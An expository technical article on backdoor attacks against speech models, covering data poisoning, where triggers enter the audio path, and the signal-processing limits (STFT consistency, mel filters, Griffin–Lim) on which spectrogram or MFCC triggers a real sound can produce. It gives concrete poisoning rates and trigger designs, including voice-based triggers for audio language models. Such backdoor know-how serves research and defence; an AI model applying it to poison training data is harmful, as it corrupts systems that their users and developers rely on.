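# Feature-space and waveform-space audio backdoor triggers, and which of them a real sound can produce

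## How speech models receive sound, and where a trigger can be inserted

A backdoor attack implants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance. BadNets, the attack on which most later work builds, stamped a small patch onto the training images of an image classifier. Researchers have since built backdoors into models that recognise spoken commands, identify speakers, transcribe speech or classify the emotion in a voice.

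In most speech models, a front end first turns the audio samples into features through a fixed or learned computation, and the model works from those features. An attacker can therefore put the trigger into the sound or write it directly into the features. Any array of audio samples is a sound of some kind, but an edited array of features may not correspond to any sound. Image classifiers mostly avoid this complication because they read pixels directly, so a patch in the pixel array is also a patch in the image file.

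### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning. Suppose a developer trains a model on one-second recordings of words such as "yes", "no" and "up". The attacker adds a short tone to a few recordings of other words and labels them all "yes", which makes "yes" the target label. The model then learns to associate the tone with "yes", much as it learns to associate the sound of each word with its own label. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set the attacker alters, can be very small. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used at most 80 poisoned recordings in their main experiments on convolutional networks, or 0.59% of a training set covering ten words.

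Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and a large drop in it would reveal the attack. In the same study, a small network trained on 30 words scored 87.58% without poisoning and 87.47% with the 80 poisoned recordings. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 86.99% to 84.63%, averaged over 16 pairings of dataset and model.

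Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's output. Papers differ on which inputs they count. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out test inputs that already belong to the target class, since a recording of "yes" that the model labels "yes" is no evidence of a backdoor. Koffas, Xu and colleagues compute the rate on the entire test set. If this is meant literally, a trigger with no effect would score about 10% on ten equally common words and about 3% on 30. The two methods give similar results near 100%, but counting the entire test set inflates the scores of weak triggers.

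The tone example is a case of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes both the audio and the label. A listener can notice that the spoken word is "no" but the label is "yes". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. *Going in Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Mozilla's Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection in which volunteers check each clip against its transcript, a check that a clean-label clip would pass and a dirty-label clip would fail.

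Clean-label attacks are harder because a model can recognise a poisoned "yes" from the word itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. When Koffas, Pajola and colleagues tried six combinations of guitar effects as triggers, dirty-label poisoning worked better with all six, and in some cases passed 50% attack success with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Clean-label poisoning was effective with only two of the six, and listeners could identify the word in only 45% of the clips that one of those two produced. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) also found clean-label attacks significantly harder on keyword datasets at a poisoning rate of 0.8%.

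*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), distinguishes attackers who supply a dataset, run the training platform or hand over a finished model, in increasing order of control. An attacker who supplies recordings can alter only those recordings, while one who supplies the model can also choose the front end and train on any features.

### From one second of sound to MFCCs

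One second of speech recorded at 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech data, consists of 16,000 samples, each a measurement of air pressure typically stored in 16 bits. At this rate, a recording can hold frequencies only up to 8 kHz, half the sampling rate.

*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard steps below. The front end cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, commonly 25 ms long and starting 10 ms apart. At 16 kHz, each frame is 400 samples long and starts 160 samples after the previous one, so neighbouring frames share 240 samples and one second of audio contains 98 whole frames.

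The front end then computes the spectrum of each frame. The result is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT):

X[m, k] = Σₙ w[n] · x[n + 160m] · e^(−2πikn/400), with n running from 0 to 399.

Here x is the recording, m the frame index, k the frequency index and w a window that fades the frame out at its edges. With 400 samples per frame, there are 201 distinct frequencies, 40 Hz apart. Each value is a complex number that encodes the strength of a frequency and its phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. The front end usually keeps the magnitude, often squared, and discards the phase, leaving a spectrogram of 98 by 201 numbers.

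The spectrogram then passes through a bank of triangular filters spaced on the mel scale, which, like human hearing, separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. One common formula is mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700). With 40 filters between 0 and 8 kHz, the lowest filter covers roughly 90 Hz and the highest about 1,000 Hz, so the highest merges about 25 of the STFT's frequencies into a single number. This step largely removes fine detail near the top of the spectrogram, whether it belongs to the speech or to a trigger. One second of audio is now represented by 98 by 40 numbers.

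The front end takes the logarithm of each filter's energy, which compresses the range between loud and soft. Many models use the resulting log-mel spectrogram as input. Others apply a discrete cosine transform to the 40 values in each frame, which describes the shape of the spectrum as a sum of smooth curves. The coefficients of those curves are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A system may keep all 40 or only the first 13 or so, which describe the spectrum's broad shape.

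The front end reduces sixteen thousand samples to 3,920 numbers or fewer, and many different sounds can produce the same numbers. The choice of front end therefore determines which triggers can reach the model. *GDBack* (2026), for example, uses an all-pass filter as its trigger. The filter delays some frequencies more than others without changing their strength. If the delays are short compared with the 25 ms frame, a front end that discards phase removes most of the trigger.

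### Learned encoders

HuBERT and WavLM replace these hand-designed steps with a neural network that turns the waveform into a vector for each short stretch of audio. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) summarises how such an encoder learns. An offline procedure, typically k-means, sorts frames of audio into clusters. The network learns to predict the clusters of hidden frames from the surrounding audio. Developers then recluster the frames and train further. The encoder needs no transcripts to produce its vectors, and a developer can build a transcriber or speaker-verification system on top of it with comparatively little labelled data. These vectors, or the discrete tokens that some systems make from them, are learned embeddings.

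Some models combine fixed and learned steps. OpenAI's transcription model Whisper computes a log-mel spectrogram and passes it to a learned encoder. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways current assistants use speech. In a cascaded system, a transcriber turns speech into text and passes the text to a language model. In an end-to-end audio language model, the encoder's vectors go directly into the language model, and they carry cues to the speaker's identity that a transcript would drop.

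A backdoor can act on a model's embeddings even when its trigger enters as sound. Yun and colleagues train an encoder so that, whenever a siren or a dog bark accompanies the speech, its internal vectors move towards a fixed vector that is useless for any later task, such as one made entirely of ones. The siren or bark is the trigger, and the fixed vector is only the training target.

### The points of insertion

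A trigger can be inserted at several points between the room and the model. The sizes below are for one second of audio at 16 kHz with the settings above.

| Point on the path | What is there | Access the attacker needs | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in the room | Speech, echoes and noise | Ability to make a sound near the microphone | Waveform-space |
| Audio samples | 16,000 numbers | Ability to edit the recording or its file | Waveform-space |
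| Spectrogram | 98 × 201 magnitudes | Access inside the front end | Feature-space |
| Log-mel values or MFCCs | 98 × 40 numbers, or fewer | Access inside the front end | Feature-space |
| Learned embedding | A sequence of vectors or tokens | Access between encoder and model | Feature-space |

A waveform-space trigger changes the audio before the front end processes it. A feature-space trigger changes the front end's output directly, not through the audio. The distinction depends on where the attacker inserts the trigger, not on the domain in which they designed it. For example, an attacker might draw a pattern in a spectrogram, convert the result to a waveform and save it as an audio file. When the model receives that file, the front end recomputes the features from the samples, and they may differ from the drawing. This is therefore a waveform-space trigger, even if the paper describes it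 entirely in terms of time and frequency.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A researcher might take a dog's bark, compute its log-mel values and add them to those of a spoken word. The pattern comes from a real sound, but this is a feature-space trigger because the sum does not describe the word and the bark heard together. Adding logarithms multiplies the energies, whereas the pressures of two sounds in the same room add.

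Spectrograms lend themselves to this sort of editing because they look like images. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) observes that techniques which perturb speech mostly imitate backdoor attacks on image classifiers, and *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the term "perturbation triggers" for both noise clips mixed into speech and patterns added to spectrograms. Chen and colleagues cite TrojanNet, an attack that places pixel patterns on the spectrum. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues instead apply guitar effects to the waveform, before the front end computes the MFCCs that the model receives.

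An attacker can insert the trigger at one point in the audio path during training and at another when the model is in use. Chen and colleagues measured the impulse response of a meeting room, which records how the room's echoes reshape a sound, and applied it by computer to 10% of the training recordings so that speech with those echoes would set off the backdoor. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to speak in that room. Krčo and colleagues make a person's natural voice the trigger, so nobody has to insert anything after training. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of unseen clips of the target speaker and on 1.7% of clips from other speakers.

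### Three levels of realizability

Whether a real sound can produce a trigger is a matter of degree, and three levels are useful, each stricter than the one before.

The existence level requires only that some waveform have the given features. Most arrays fail even this requirement when phase is kept, because the frames overlap. 98 frames contain 39,200 real numbers computed from at most 16,000 samples, so most arrays of that shape are not the STFT of any waveform.

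At the storage level, the waveform must survive the system's sampling rate and bit depth. Koffas, Xu and colleagues used a 21 kHz tone, above the range of human hearing, and had to convert their 16 kHz dataset to 44.1 kHz because 16 kHz audio cannot hold a tone that high. Converting the tone to 16 kHz filters it out or, if the filtering is inadequate, folds it down to an audible 5 kHz. In 16-bit storage, samples beyond full scale are clipped, and a component far weaker than one step of the scale is lost in rounding error.

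At the recording level, someone must be able to play or speak the trigger in a room, where a microphone picks it up together with a person's speech. Chen and colleagues write the received signal as h ∗ T(x) + n, where T(x) is the speech with its trigger, h is the room's impulse response, ∗ is convolution and n is noise. They call this over-the-air activation, in contrast to "over-the-line" injection of an undistorted file. Yun and colleagues also require the trigger to work whatever the person says and whenever it starts, since the attacker controls neither. They rule out sounds that would harm a clean model's performance, such as music loud enough to drown out the speaker.

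A trigger's level depends on both the system and the pattern. Audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot store the 21 kHz tone, but Koffas, Xu and colleagues played it from a laptop and confirmed that a smartphone's microphone registered it. The guitar effects can be stored easily, but a person cannot produce a phaser effect while speaking, so an attacker in the room would have to play a processed recording. A room's echoes and a speaker's own voice arise at the recording level. Storage and playback both alter the waveform of other triggers, and only a test can show whether enough of the pattern remains for the model to respond.

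### Problem space, feature space and side-effect features

The same difficulty arises wherever a model receives a description of an object instead of the object itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines general terms for it. The paper covers evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and its experiments use Android malware, but the definitions also apply here. The problem space Z contains the real objects, such as programs, documents, images or sounds. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector of numbers x = φ(z), and the feature space contains those vectors. For speech, Z contains the waveforms and φ is the front end. The definition of φ includes mappings that a network computes internally, so it covers learned encoders too.

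To change features x by δ, an attacker in the problem space must find a new object z′ whose features are x + δ, or close to it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is harder for software than for sound because a program's features give no smooth direction in which to edit the code. The usual speech front end has no exact inverse, but it is differentiable almost everywhere, so an attacker can follow gradients from the features back to the audio samples.

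The new object must also satisfy four kinds of constraint. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its meaning or function, it must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive ordinary preprocessing. For a spoken command, this would mean that the attacker can make the sound or edit it in, the words remain intelligible, nothing sounds odd to a listener, and the trigger survives noise filtering.

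Meeting such constraints changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. In the malware case, adding one system call to an app also means adding valid parameters and importing the call's dependencies, all of which appear in the app's features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so the real object ends up at x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Similarly, a sound meant to create a bright spot in one frame of a spectrogram also changes the neighbouring frames, because every sample away from the ends of the recording lies in at least two of the 25 ms frames. The changes to neighbouring frames are part of η, and room echoes add to it. Side-effect features follow no particular direction, so they can push the model's output towards the attacker's goal or away from it.

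## Which spectrograms belong to a real sound

For a spectrogram, linear algebra gives the side-effect features exactly. Their size depends on the frame length, the window and the hop (the distance between the starts of neighbouring frames). The calculation is easiest when the array keeps its phase, because the equations are then all linear. With magnitudes alone, it is harder to tell whether any waveform fits a given array.

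### The STFT as a linear map

Each STFT value is a weighted sum of audio samples, so the transform is linear and can be written as a matrix S, with one column for each sample and one row for each number in the complex spectrogram. Because the frames overlap, S has more rows than columns. Its range, the set of its possible outputs, is a subspace with no more dimensions than the recording has samples. An array is the STFT of some waveform if and only if it lies in this range. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, derived the constraints that a set of complex numbers must satisfy to be the STFT of a real signal. A spectrogram that satisfies them is called consistent.

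The inverse STFT, S⁺, goes from an array back to a waveform. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to each frame, which gives a short stretch of samples yₘ for frame m, and then merges the overlapping stretches:

x̂[l] = Σₘ w[l − 160m] · yₘ[l − 160m] / Σₘ w[l − 160m]²

The formula sets each sample to a weighted average of the values implied by the frames that contain it, with more weight on frames in which the window is larger at that sample. If the frames all imply the same value, the formula returns that value. The result is the waveform whose STFT is closest to the array in the least-squares sense.

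Taking the STFT of the waveform S⁺(X) gives a new array, P(X) = S(S⁺(X)). The array X is consistent if and only if P(X) = X. If X is the STFT of a waveform x, the inverse returns x, and transforming x again returns X. Conversely, if P(X) = X, then X is the STFT of the waveform S⁺(X). Yatabe (2020) uses this test in *Consistent ICA*, a paper on separating mixed voices, and points out that the inverse STFT maps the inconsistent part of an array to zero. The inconsistent part of a drawn trigger therefore never reaches the audio, at any playback volume.

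If an attacker adds a pattern δ to the complex spectrogram X of a real recording, converting the result to audio and back produces X + P(δ), because P is linear and P(X) = X. In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, the side-effect features are η = P(δ) − δ, which depend only on δ.

### A stamp on three samples of silence

The smallest useful example has a waveform of three samples, x₀, x₁ and x₂. The frames are two samples long, the window is rectangular (all ones) and the hop is one sample. Frame one contains x₀ and x₁, and frame two contains x₁ and x₂. A two-point Fourier transform has two bins, which hold the sum and the difference of the two samples:

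- frame one: x₀ + x₁ and x₀ − x₁
- frame two: x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂

The spectrogram has four numbers and the waveform only three, so the four numbers must satisfy one equation. This equation arises because both frames contain x₁. If the array is (a, b), (c, d), frame one gives x₁ = (a − b)/2 and frame two gives x₁ = (c + d)/2, so the array is consistent exactly when a − b = c + d.

Silence gives (0, 0), (0, 0). Stamping a 1 into the second bin of frame one changes the array to (0, 1), (0, 0). The equation no longer holds, because its two sides are −1 and 0. Inverting frame one gives the samples (0.5, −0.5), and inverting frame two gives (0, 0). The frames give different values for x₁, −0.5 and 0, which the inverse STFT averages to −0.25. The least-squares waveform is (0.5, −0.25, 0).

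Its spectrogram is (0.25, 0.75), (−0.25, −0.25). The stamp has shrunk from 1 to 0.75, and the other three cells, which were empty in the drawing, now each have a magnitude of 0.25. The total energy (the sum of the squared values) has dropped from 1 to 0.75. A second projection would change nothing, since 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 − 0.25.

Some patterns become silence when converted to sound. The array (1, −1), (−1, −1) has a magnitude of 1 in every cell, but frame one gives x₁ = 1 and frame two gives x₁ = −1. These average to 0, and the other two samples are also 0, so the sound is silent.

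A model that takes magnitudes as input ignores these signs, but no choice of signs lets a real sound produce the stamp on silence. Both bins of frame two must be zero, so x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, which makes x₁ and x₂ both zero. The first bin of frame one must also be zero, so x₀ is zero too. The only sound that meets these conditions is silence, and its second bin in frame one has magnitude 0 instead of 1.

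Other stamps do better. Of the four sets of magnitudes in the table, the first two come from stamping silence and the last two from stamping the constant waveform (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose magnitudes before stamping are (1, 0), (1, 0).

| Magnitudes in frame one | Magnitudes in frame two | A waveform that has them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | None |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | None |
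| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) |

Extending the stamp over both frames turns it into a steady tone at the highest frequency this sampling rate allows, which is a real sound. On the constant waveform, a real sound can produce a stamp of height 2 but not one of height 1. If the spectrogram keeps only magnitudes, whether a real sound can produce a stamp depends on the sound being stamped, and the resulting waveform may look nothing like the original.

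### Counting dimensions in one second of speech

The same count applies to real speech. Many front ends pad each 400-sample frame with 112 zeros and apply a 512-point transform, which yields values at 257 frequencies. The values at the lowest and highest frequencies are real and the other 255 are complex, so each frame holds 512 real numbers. With a hop of 160 samples, the 98 frames cover all but the last 80 of the 16,000 samples.

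| One second at 16 kHz | Count |
|---|---|
| Real numbers in the complex spectrogram | 98 × 512 = 50,176 |
| Magnitudes | 98 × 257 = 25,186 |
| Audio samples behind them | 15,920 |

Consistent spectrograms therefore occupy at most 15,920 of 50,176 dimensions. The other 34,256 correspond to no sound, 10,976 because the padded part of each frame must be zeros and 23,280 because frames must have the same samples where they overlap.

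These counts give a rough idea of how much of an arbitrary pattern survives conversion to audio. Suppose the pattern consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², one for each of the 50,176 dimensions. Its expected energy is 50,176σ². With the least-squares inverse, P is an orthogonal projection, so it keeps σ² of expected energy for each dimension of its range, or 15,920σ² in total. This is 32% of the original expected energy, so the pattern loses about 5 dB and its RMS amplitude falls to 56% of its original value.

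This figure comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that the attacker writes phases as well as magnitudes, chooses the numbers without regard to the window, and loses nothing to clipping or rounding when saving the file. The figure also describes energy rather than attack success rate, and a model might respond to the surviving third or fail to respond even when most of the pattern is intact.

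Stamping a single cell gives nearly the same share. Away from the ends of the recording and the edges of the frequency range, the stamped cell keeps 160/512, or 31%, of its value. Slightly under 10% of the stamped energy stays in the cell, about 21% spreads into its neighbours, and the other 69% disappears.

Shortening the hop increases these losses. Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, define the redundancy of an STFT as the number of frequency channels divided by the hop, which is 512/160 = 3.2 for this front end. The share of a random pattern's energy that survives is roughly one divided by the redundancy. Halving the hop to 80 samples would double the number of frames without adding information about the sound, and only about 16% of the energy would survive.

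Magnitudes have no equally simple formula, because taking absolute values is not a linear operation. But as the waveform varies over its 15,920 samples, the magnitudes trace out a set of at most 15,920 dimensions inside a space of 25,186, so a randomly chosen array of magnitudes almost certainly belongs to no sound. The same is true of the unpadded 400-point transform, whose 98 × 201 = 19,698 magnitudes still outnumber the samples. Looking at a spectrogram is little help in telling whether it belongs to a sound. *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (Marafioti, Holighaus and colleagues, 2019) warns that a matrix from a generative network can look correct and still be very far from the STFT of any signal.

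### Why sharp-edged patches lose more than tones or noise

A random pattern is only a benchmark, and specific patterns can keep anywhere from none to all of their energy. The complex spectrogram of a real tone or noise burst is already consistent and keeps all of its energy, because adding it is the same as mixing two sounds. A bright rectangle with dark surroundings conflicts with two properties of the STFT.

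Frame overlap blurs the edges of a spectrogram pattern in time. The closest a sound can come to filling only one column is a click at the centre of a frame. With a Hann window, a common bell-shaped window that falls to zero at its edges, the click still appears in each neighbouring frame at about a tenth of its magnitude, or 20 dB down. That is easy to see on a logarithmic scale if those frames are otherwise quiet.

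Dark patches blur in the same way. Balušík and Rajmic (2026), in *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior*, silenced 2,048 consecutive samples of a recording and computed its STFT with a 2,048-sample window and a hop of 512. Seven columns changed, but only one became exactly zero. When they blanked four columns of the spectrogram and converted it to audio, the gap in the waveform faded gradually at its edges. In the speech front end above, an attacker who wants one completely empty frame has to silence 400 samples, which also removes part of each of the two frames on either side.

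Cutting a steady tone into frames and fading each one in and out with a window spreads the tone over nearby frequencies, an effect called leakage. With a 400-sample Hann window and a 400-point transform, a tone at the exact centre of a bin also appears at half strength in the bins above and below, so a real sound can't produce a bright line one bin wide with nothing beside it. The spread is mostly local, and Yatabe notes that it stays within a few bins for a reasonable window.

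Yatabe projected an artificial spectrogram with a pulse-like spike, and the spike spread along the frequency axis. He also deleted a random half of the cells in a speech recording's spectrogram, and the projection filled the holes and smoothed the spectrogram. A second projection changed neither spectrogram any further. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* applies the projection to music and to a synthetic pattern with random phases, and describes the result as smoothing along both axes.

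Blurred edges are not the only problem, because the flat interior of a patch is also unnatural. For a Gaussian window and a continuous STFT, Marafioti and colleagues give an exact condition on the logarithm M of the magnitude, which they credit to earlier work by Portnoff:

λ · ∂²M/∂t² + (1/λ) · ∂²M/∂f² = −2π

Here t is time, f is frequency and λ describes how wide the window is in time compared with frequency. Wherever the magnitude is not zero, a weighted sum of the curvatures in time and frequency must equal the same negative number. A click satisfies this condition by curving only along the time axis, and a steady tone by curving only along the frequency axis. A patch of constant brightness has no curvature in either direction, so the left-hand side is 0 and no sound can produce the patch.

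Steady noise has a flat spectrum only on average. A single spectrogram of it has scattered peaks and deep dips, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar values over roughly the width of the window. An attacker can approximate a flat block in the array with a burst of band-limited noise, but the cells inside the block will vary, and the burst will change a little each time unless the attacker replays the same recording.

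Speech front ends use other windows and sample the STFT coarsely, so the equation holds only approximately for them. Marafioti and colleagues found that discretizing the equation directly was prone to error at moderate redundancy, so they instead measured the correlation between the curvatures in the time and frequency directions. This correlation equals 1 when the equation holds exactly and falls towards 0 for inconsistent magnitudes.

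In a small experiment reported in *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement*, Wisdom, Hershey and colleagues (2018) tested an edit less crude than a patch. They mixed clean speech with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, then suppressed the noise by multiplying each cell of the noisy spectrogram by an ideal factor calculated from the clean speech. The resulting array was still inconsistent. Projection reduced its squared magnitude error against the clean speech from 0.0158 to 0.00957, or by about 39%. Projection helped because the target was itself a real sound, whereas it moves the array away from the target when the target is a drawn patch.

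### Recovering a waveform from magnitudes alone

A trigger drawn on a magnitude spectrogram comes without phases, so anyone who wants to hear it must supply them. The standard method is an algorithm that Griffin and Lim published in 1984. It works as follows:

1. Attach a starting phase to every cell of the target magnitudes. The phases can be random, all zero or copied from the original recording.
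2. Apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
3. Take the STFT of that waveform, keep its phases and discard its magnitudes.
4. Attach those phases to the target magnitudes and return to step 2.

*RIPPLE* (2026) writes the loop as φ ← ∠S(S⁺(m·e^(iφ))), where m is the target magnitude, φ is the phase and ∠ extracts the phase. After enough rounds, a final inverse STFT gives the waveform. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) attributes the method's success to the same overlap and leakage that blur a patch, because they make neighbouring cells share information from which the algorithm can work out the phases.

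Oyamada, Kameoka and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network-Based Approach to Signal Reconstruction from Magnitude Spectrograms*, write the quantity that the algorithm reduces as

J(φ) = ‖m·e^(iφ) − P(m·e^(iφ))‖²

which is the squared distance from the current array to the nearest consistent one. J never rises. Steps 2 and 3 find the consistent array closest to the current one, and step 4 finds the array with the right magnitudes closest to that. At the lowest possible value of J, the waveform is also the one whose magnitudes come closest to the target in total squared error, because the best phase for each cell is always the waveform's own.

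The error in the Griffin-Lim algorithm never rises, but it may not reach its lowest possible value. The arrays with the right magnitudes form a curved set instead of a subspace, so the algorithm can stop where the error is only lower than at nearby points. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes it as converging to a local minimum. Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi (2015), in *STFT Phase Retrieval*, report that in practice it can reach the global minimum when neighbouring frames overlap substantially, though no theorem guarantees this.

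The algorithm can fail on artificial magnitudes for two reasons, and the three-sample example shows both. For the stamp on silence, the target is (0, 1), (0, 0). If the stamped cell starts with a positive sign, one pass gives the waveform (0.5, −0.25, 0). The stamped cell is still positive, so step 4 recreates the starting array and later passes change nothing. The error J is 0.25, and no sound has a lower error.

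The target (1, 2), (1, 0) is different because the waveform (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) matches it exactly. Suppose the algorithm starts with the phases of the constant waveform, which are all positive. Inverting the frames gives (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and averaging the shared sample gives (1.5, 0, 0.5). The spectrogram of that waveform is (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, −0.5). Every cell with a non-zero target is still positive, so the algorithm stops there with an error of 1, even though (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) has an error of 0. The algorithm stalls especially easily with a two-point transform because the phases can only be plus or minus. With longer frames, phases can change gradually, so stalling is less likely but still possible.

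A reconstruction can fail because the magnitudes were inconsistent or because the algorithm chose the phases badly. Marafioti and colleagues observe that, once an algorithm has filled in the phases, the cause can no longer be identified from the remaining error. If a trigger survives Griffin–Lim, the attacker has a sound that carries it. A trigger that does not survive may be physically impossible, or a better algorithm might preserve it. Published round-trip tests, in which researchers measure what remains of a trigger after reconstruction, cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

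Oyamada and colleagues say that Griffin–Lim may never produce high-quality audio from an artificially created magnitude spectrogram, however long it runs. Their listening test used magnitudes from real speech, so an exact waveform always existed. Five listeners compared Griffin–Lim after 400 iterations with a neural network the team had trained for the same task, and preferred the network in 76% of 50 pairs. The test was small and the frames overlapped by only half, but it suggests that Griffin–Lim can lose something audible even when an exact waveform exists.

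More overlap between frames improves reconstruction. In Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak's 2021 comparison of three reconstruction algorithms, including an accelerated Griffin–Lim with 100 iterations, quality improved as redundancy rose from 2 to 32 on speech, synthesised piano and electronic music. Each algorithm performed best with different settings. The 2019 paper gives 4 as the minimum redundancy for working reliably with magnitudes. An attacker cannot choose the redundancy because the target model's front end fixes it, and the front end described above has a redundancy of only 3.2.

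### When magnitudes determine the waveform

If a sound has the target magnitudes, usually few other sounds do. A waveform x and its inverted copy −x always have the same magnitudes and sound alike. Jaganathan and colleagues proved that, apart from this kind of ambiguity, the STFT magnitudes determine almost every signal with no zero samples, as long as neighbouring frames overlap.

The result requires frames to overlap. For example, with a two-sample frame and a hop of two, one frame can reach only the first sample of a three-sample waveform while the next holds the other two. The waveforms (1, 2, 3) and (1, −2, −3) then have identical magnitudes, because the frames share no samples and the sign of one can change without affecting the other. Likewise, when silence lasts longer than a frame, flipping the sign of everything after it leaves the magnitudes unchanged.

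Their theorem also requires a transform at least twice as long as the frame. A 512-point transform of a 400-sample frame is too short, so for ordinary speech front ends the theorem makes uniqueness plausible but does not prove it. *Non-Uniqueness Theory in Sampled STFT Phase Retrieval* (Grohs and Liehr, 2023) proves that uniqueness can fail for signals in continuous time. For any window and any regular sampling grid, however fine, there are two functions that differ by more than a global phase but have the same magnitudes at every grid point. The two results are compatible because Jaganathan and colleagues exclude a negligible set of finite signals, whereas Grohs and Liehr construct special functions on a continuous line.

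In practice, an attacker who must match STFT magnitudes exactly has almost no freedom to choose a quieter or more natural sound. The attacker has far more freedom when the model takes mel features as input.

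## Which MFCCs and learned embeddings a sound can produce

Most possible spectrograms correspond to no sound because a spectrogram has more values than the recording has samples. Log-mel spectrograms and MFCCs have fewer values than the recording has samples. The 98 frames of one second of speech cover 15,920 samples, but a log-mel spectrogram with 40 bands has only 3,920 values, and 13 MFCCs per frame come to 1,274. An attacker therefore has about four samples to adjust for each log-mel value and about twelve for each MFCC.

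Many sounds therefore have the same MFCC array. Fixing all 1,274 values still leaves roughly 14,600 degrees of freedom, which the attacker can use to make the sound quieter or more like speech.

The last column of the table below gives an upper bound on the number of independent directions that real sounds can fill. Deltas, which many systems append to the MFCCs, are the slopes of each coefficient over time, and second deltas are the slopes of the deltas. The last row is for the base version of WavLM, a learned encoder.

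| Features for one second at 16 kHz | Numbers in the array | Dimensions that sound can fill, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Complex spectrogram, 512-point transform | 50,176 | 15,920 |
| Log-mel values, 40 bands | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| 13 MFCCs | 1,274 | 1,274 |
| 13 MFCCs with deltas and second deltas | 3,822 | 1,274 |
| WavLM vectors | 38,400 | 16,000 |

Sounds may be unable to produce some feature arrays even when the upper limit on the dimension of the set they can produce is high. For example, the squares of real numbers form a one-dimensional set, but none of them is negative. Mel features have similar limits.

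### Building a single frame

An isolated MFCC vector is often reachable. Suppose the attacker wants 13 particular MFCCs in one frame and does not care about the rest of the recording:

1. Choose values for the 27 missing coefficients, such as zero, and undo the cosine transform. This gives 40 log energies.
2. Take exponentials to get 40 positive mel energies.
3. Find a non-negative energy for each of the 201 frequencies so that the mel filters add up to those 40 values.
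4. Attach phases and apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives 400 samples.
5. Divide by the window, since the front end will multiply by it.

Step 3 can fail outright, but step 4 always works because a frame of 400 real samples can have any 201 magnitudes. Step 5 requires very large sample values near the edges of the frame, where the window is close to zero, unless the phases concentrate the sound in the middle.

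### Limits set by the filters and the window

Neighbouring mel filters overlap, so energy at most frequencies counts towards two bands. The second of the 40 filters runs from about 44 to 142 Hz. With a 400-point transform, it contains only two of the transform's frequencies, 80 and 120 Hz. The first filter also picks up 80 Hz, and the third picks up 120 Hz. For triangular filters of height one, the weights at 80 Hz are 0.755 in the second filter and 0.245 in the first. At 120 Hz they are 0.433 in the second and 0.567 in the third. Because energies cannot be negative, the three band energies must satisfy

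E₂ ≤ 3.08 · E₁ + 0.76 · E₃

If bands one and three are equally loud, band two can exceed them by at most a factor of 3.85, or just under 6 dB, so no sound can produce a stamp that lifts band two 10 dB above both neighbours. Higher filters contain more frequencies, some close to the filter's centre, so the limit rises to more than 16 dB near 7 kHz. Some toolkits round the filter edges to the transform's frequencies, which changes these figures.

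The limit matters most for models that take log-mel values or all 40 MFCCs as input. Thirteen MFCCs describe only a smooth curve across the bands, so the attacker can choose the other 27 coefficients to avoid an impossible peak.

Window leakage tightens the limit for steady sounds. A 400-sample Hann window spreads a pure tone over 160 Hz, which is wider than any of the ten lowest mel filters. For a steady tone at 80 Hz, leakage into 40 and 120 Hz leaves the second mel band only 2.6 dB above the first.

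### Limits set by time, deltas and scaling

Frame overlap also limits which mel features and MFCCs a sound can produce. Adjacent frames share 60% of their samples, and even a click at the centre of a frame is only about 20 dB weaker in the neighbouring frames.

Deltas bring back linear constraints like those on the complex spectrogram. A common formula for the delta of a coefficient c at frame t is

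d[t] = (c[t+1] − c[t−1] + 2 · (c[t+2] − c[t−2])) / 10

If an attacker adds 10 to one coefficient in frame t, the deltas in frames t−2 to t+2 must change by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. An attacker who edits only the static coefficients, or only the deltas, creates an array that no sound produces. When the array includes second deltas, the static coefficients determine the other two thirds of its values, so a sound can't vary those independently, even though the recording has far more samples than the array has values.

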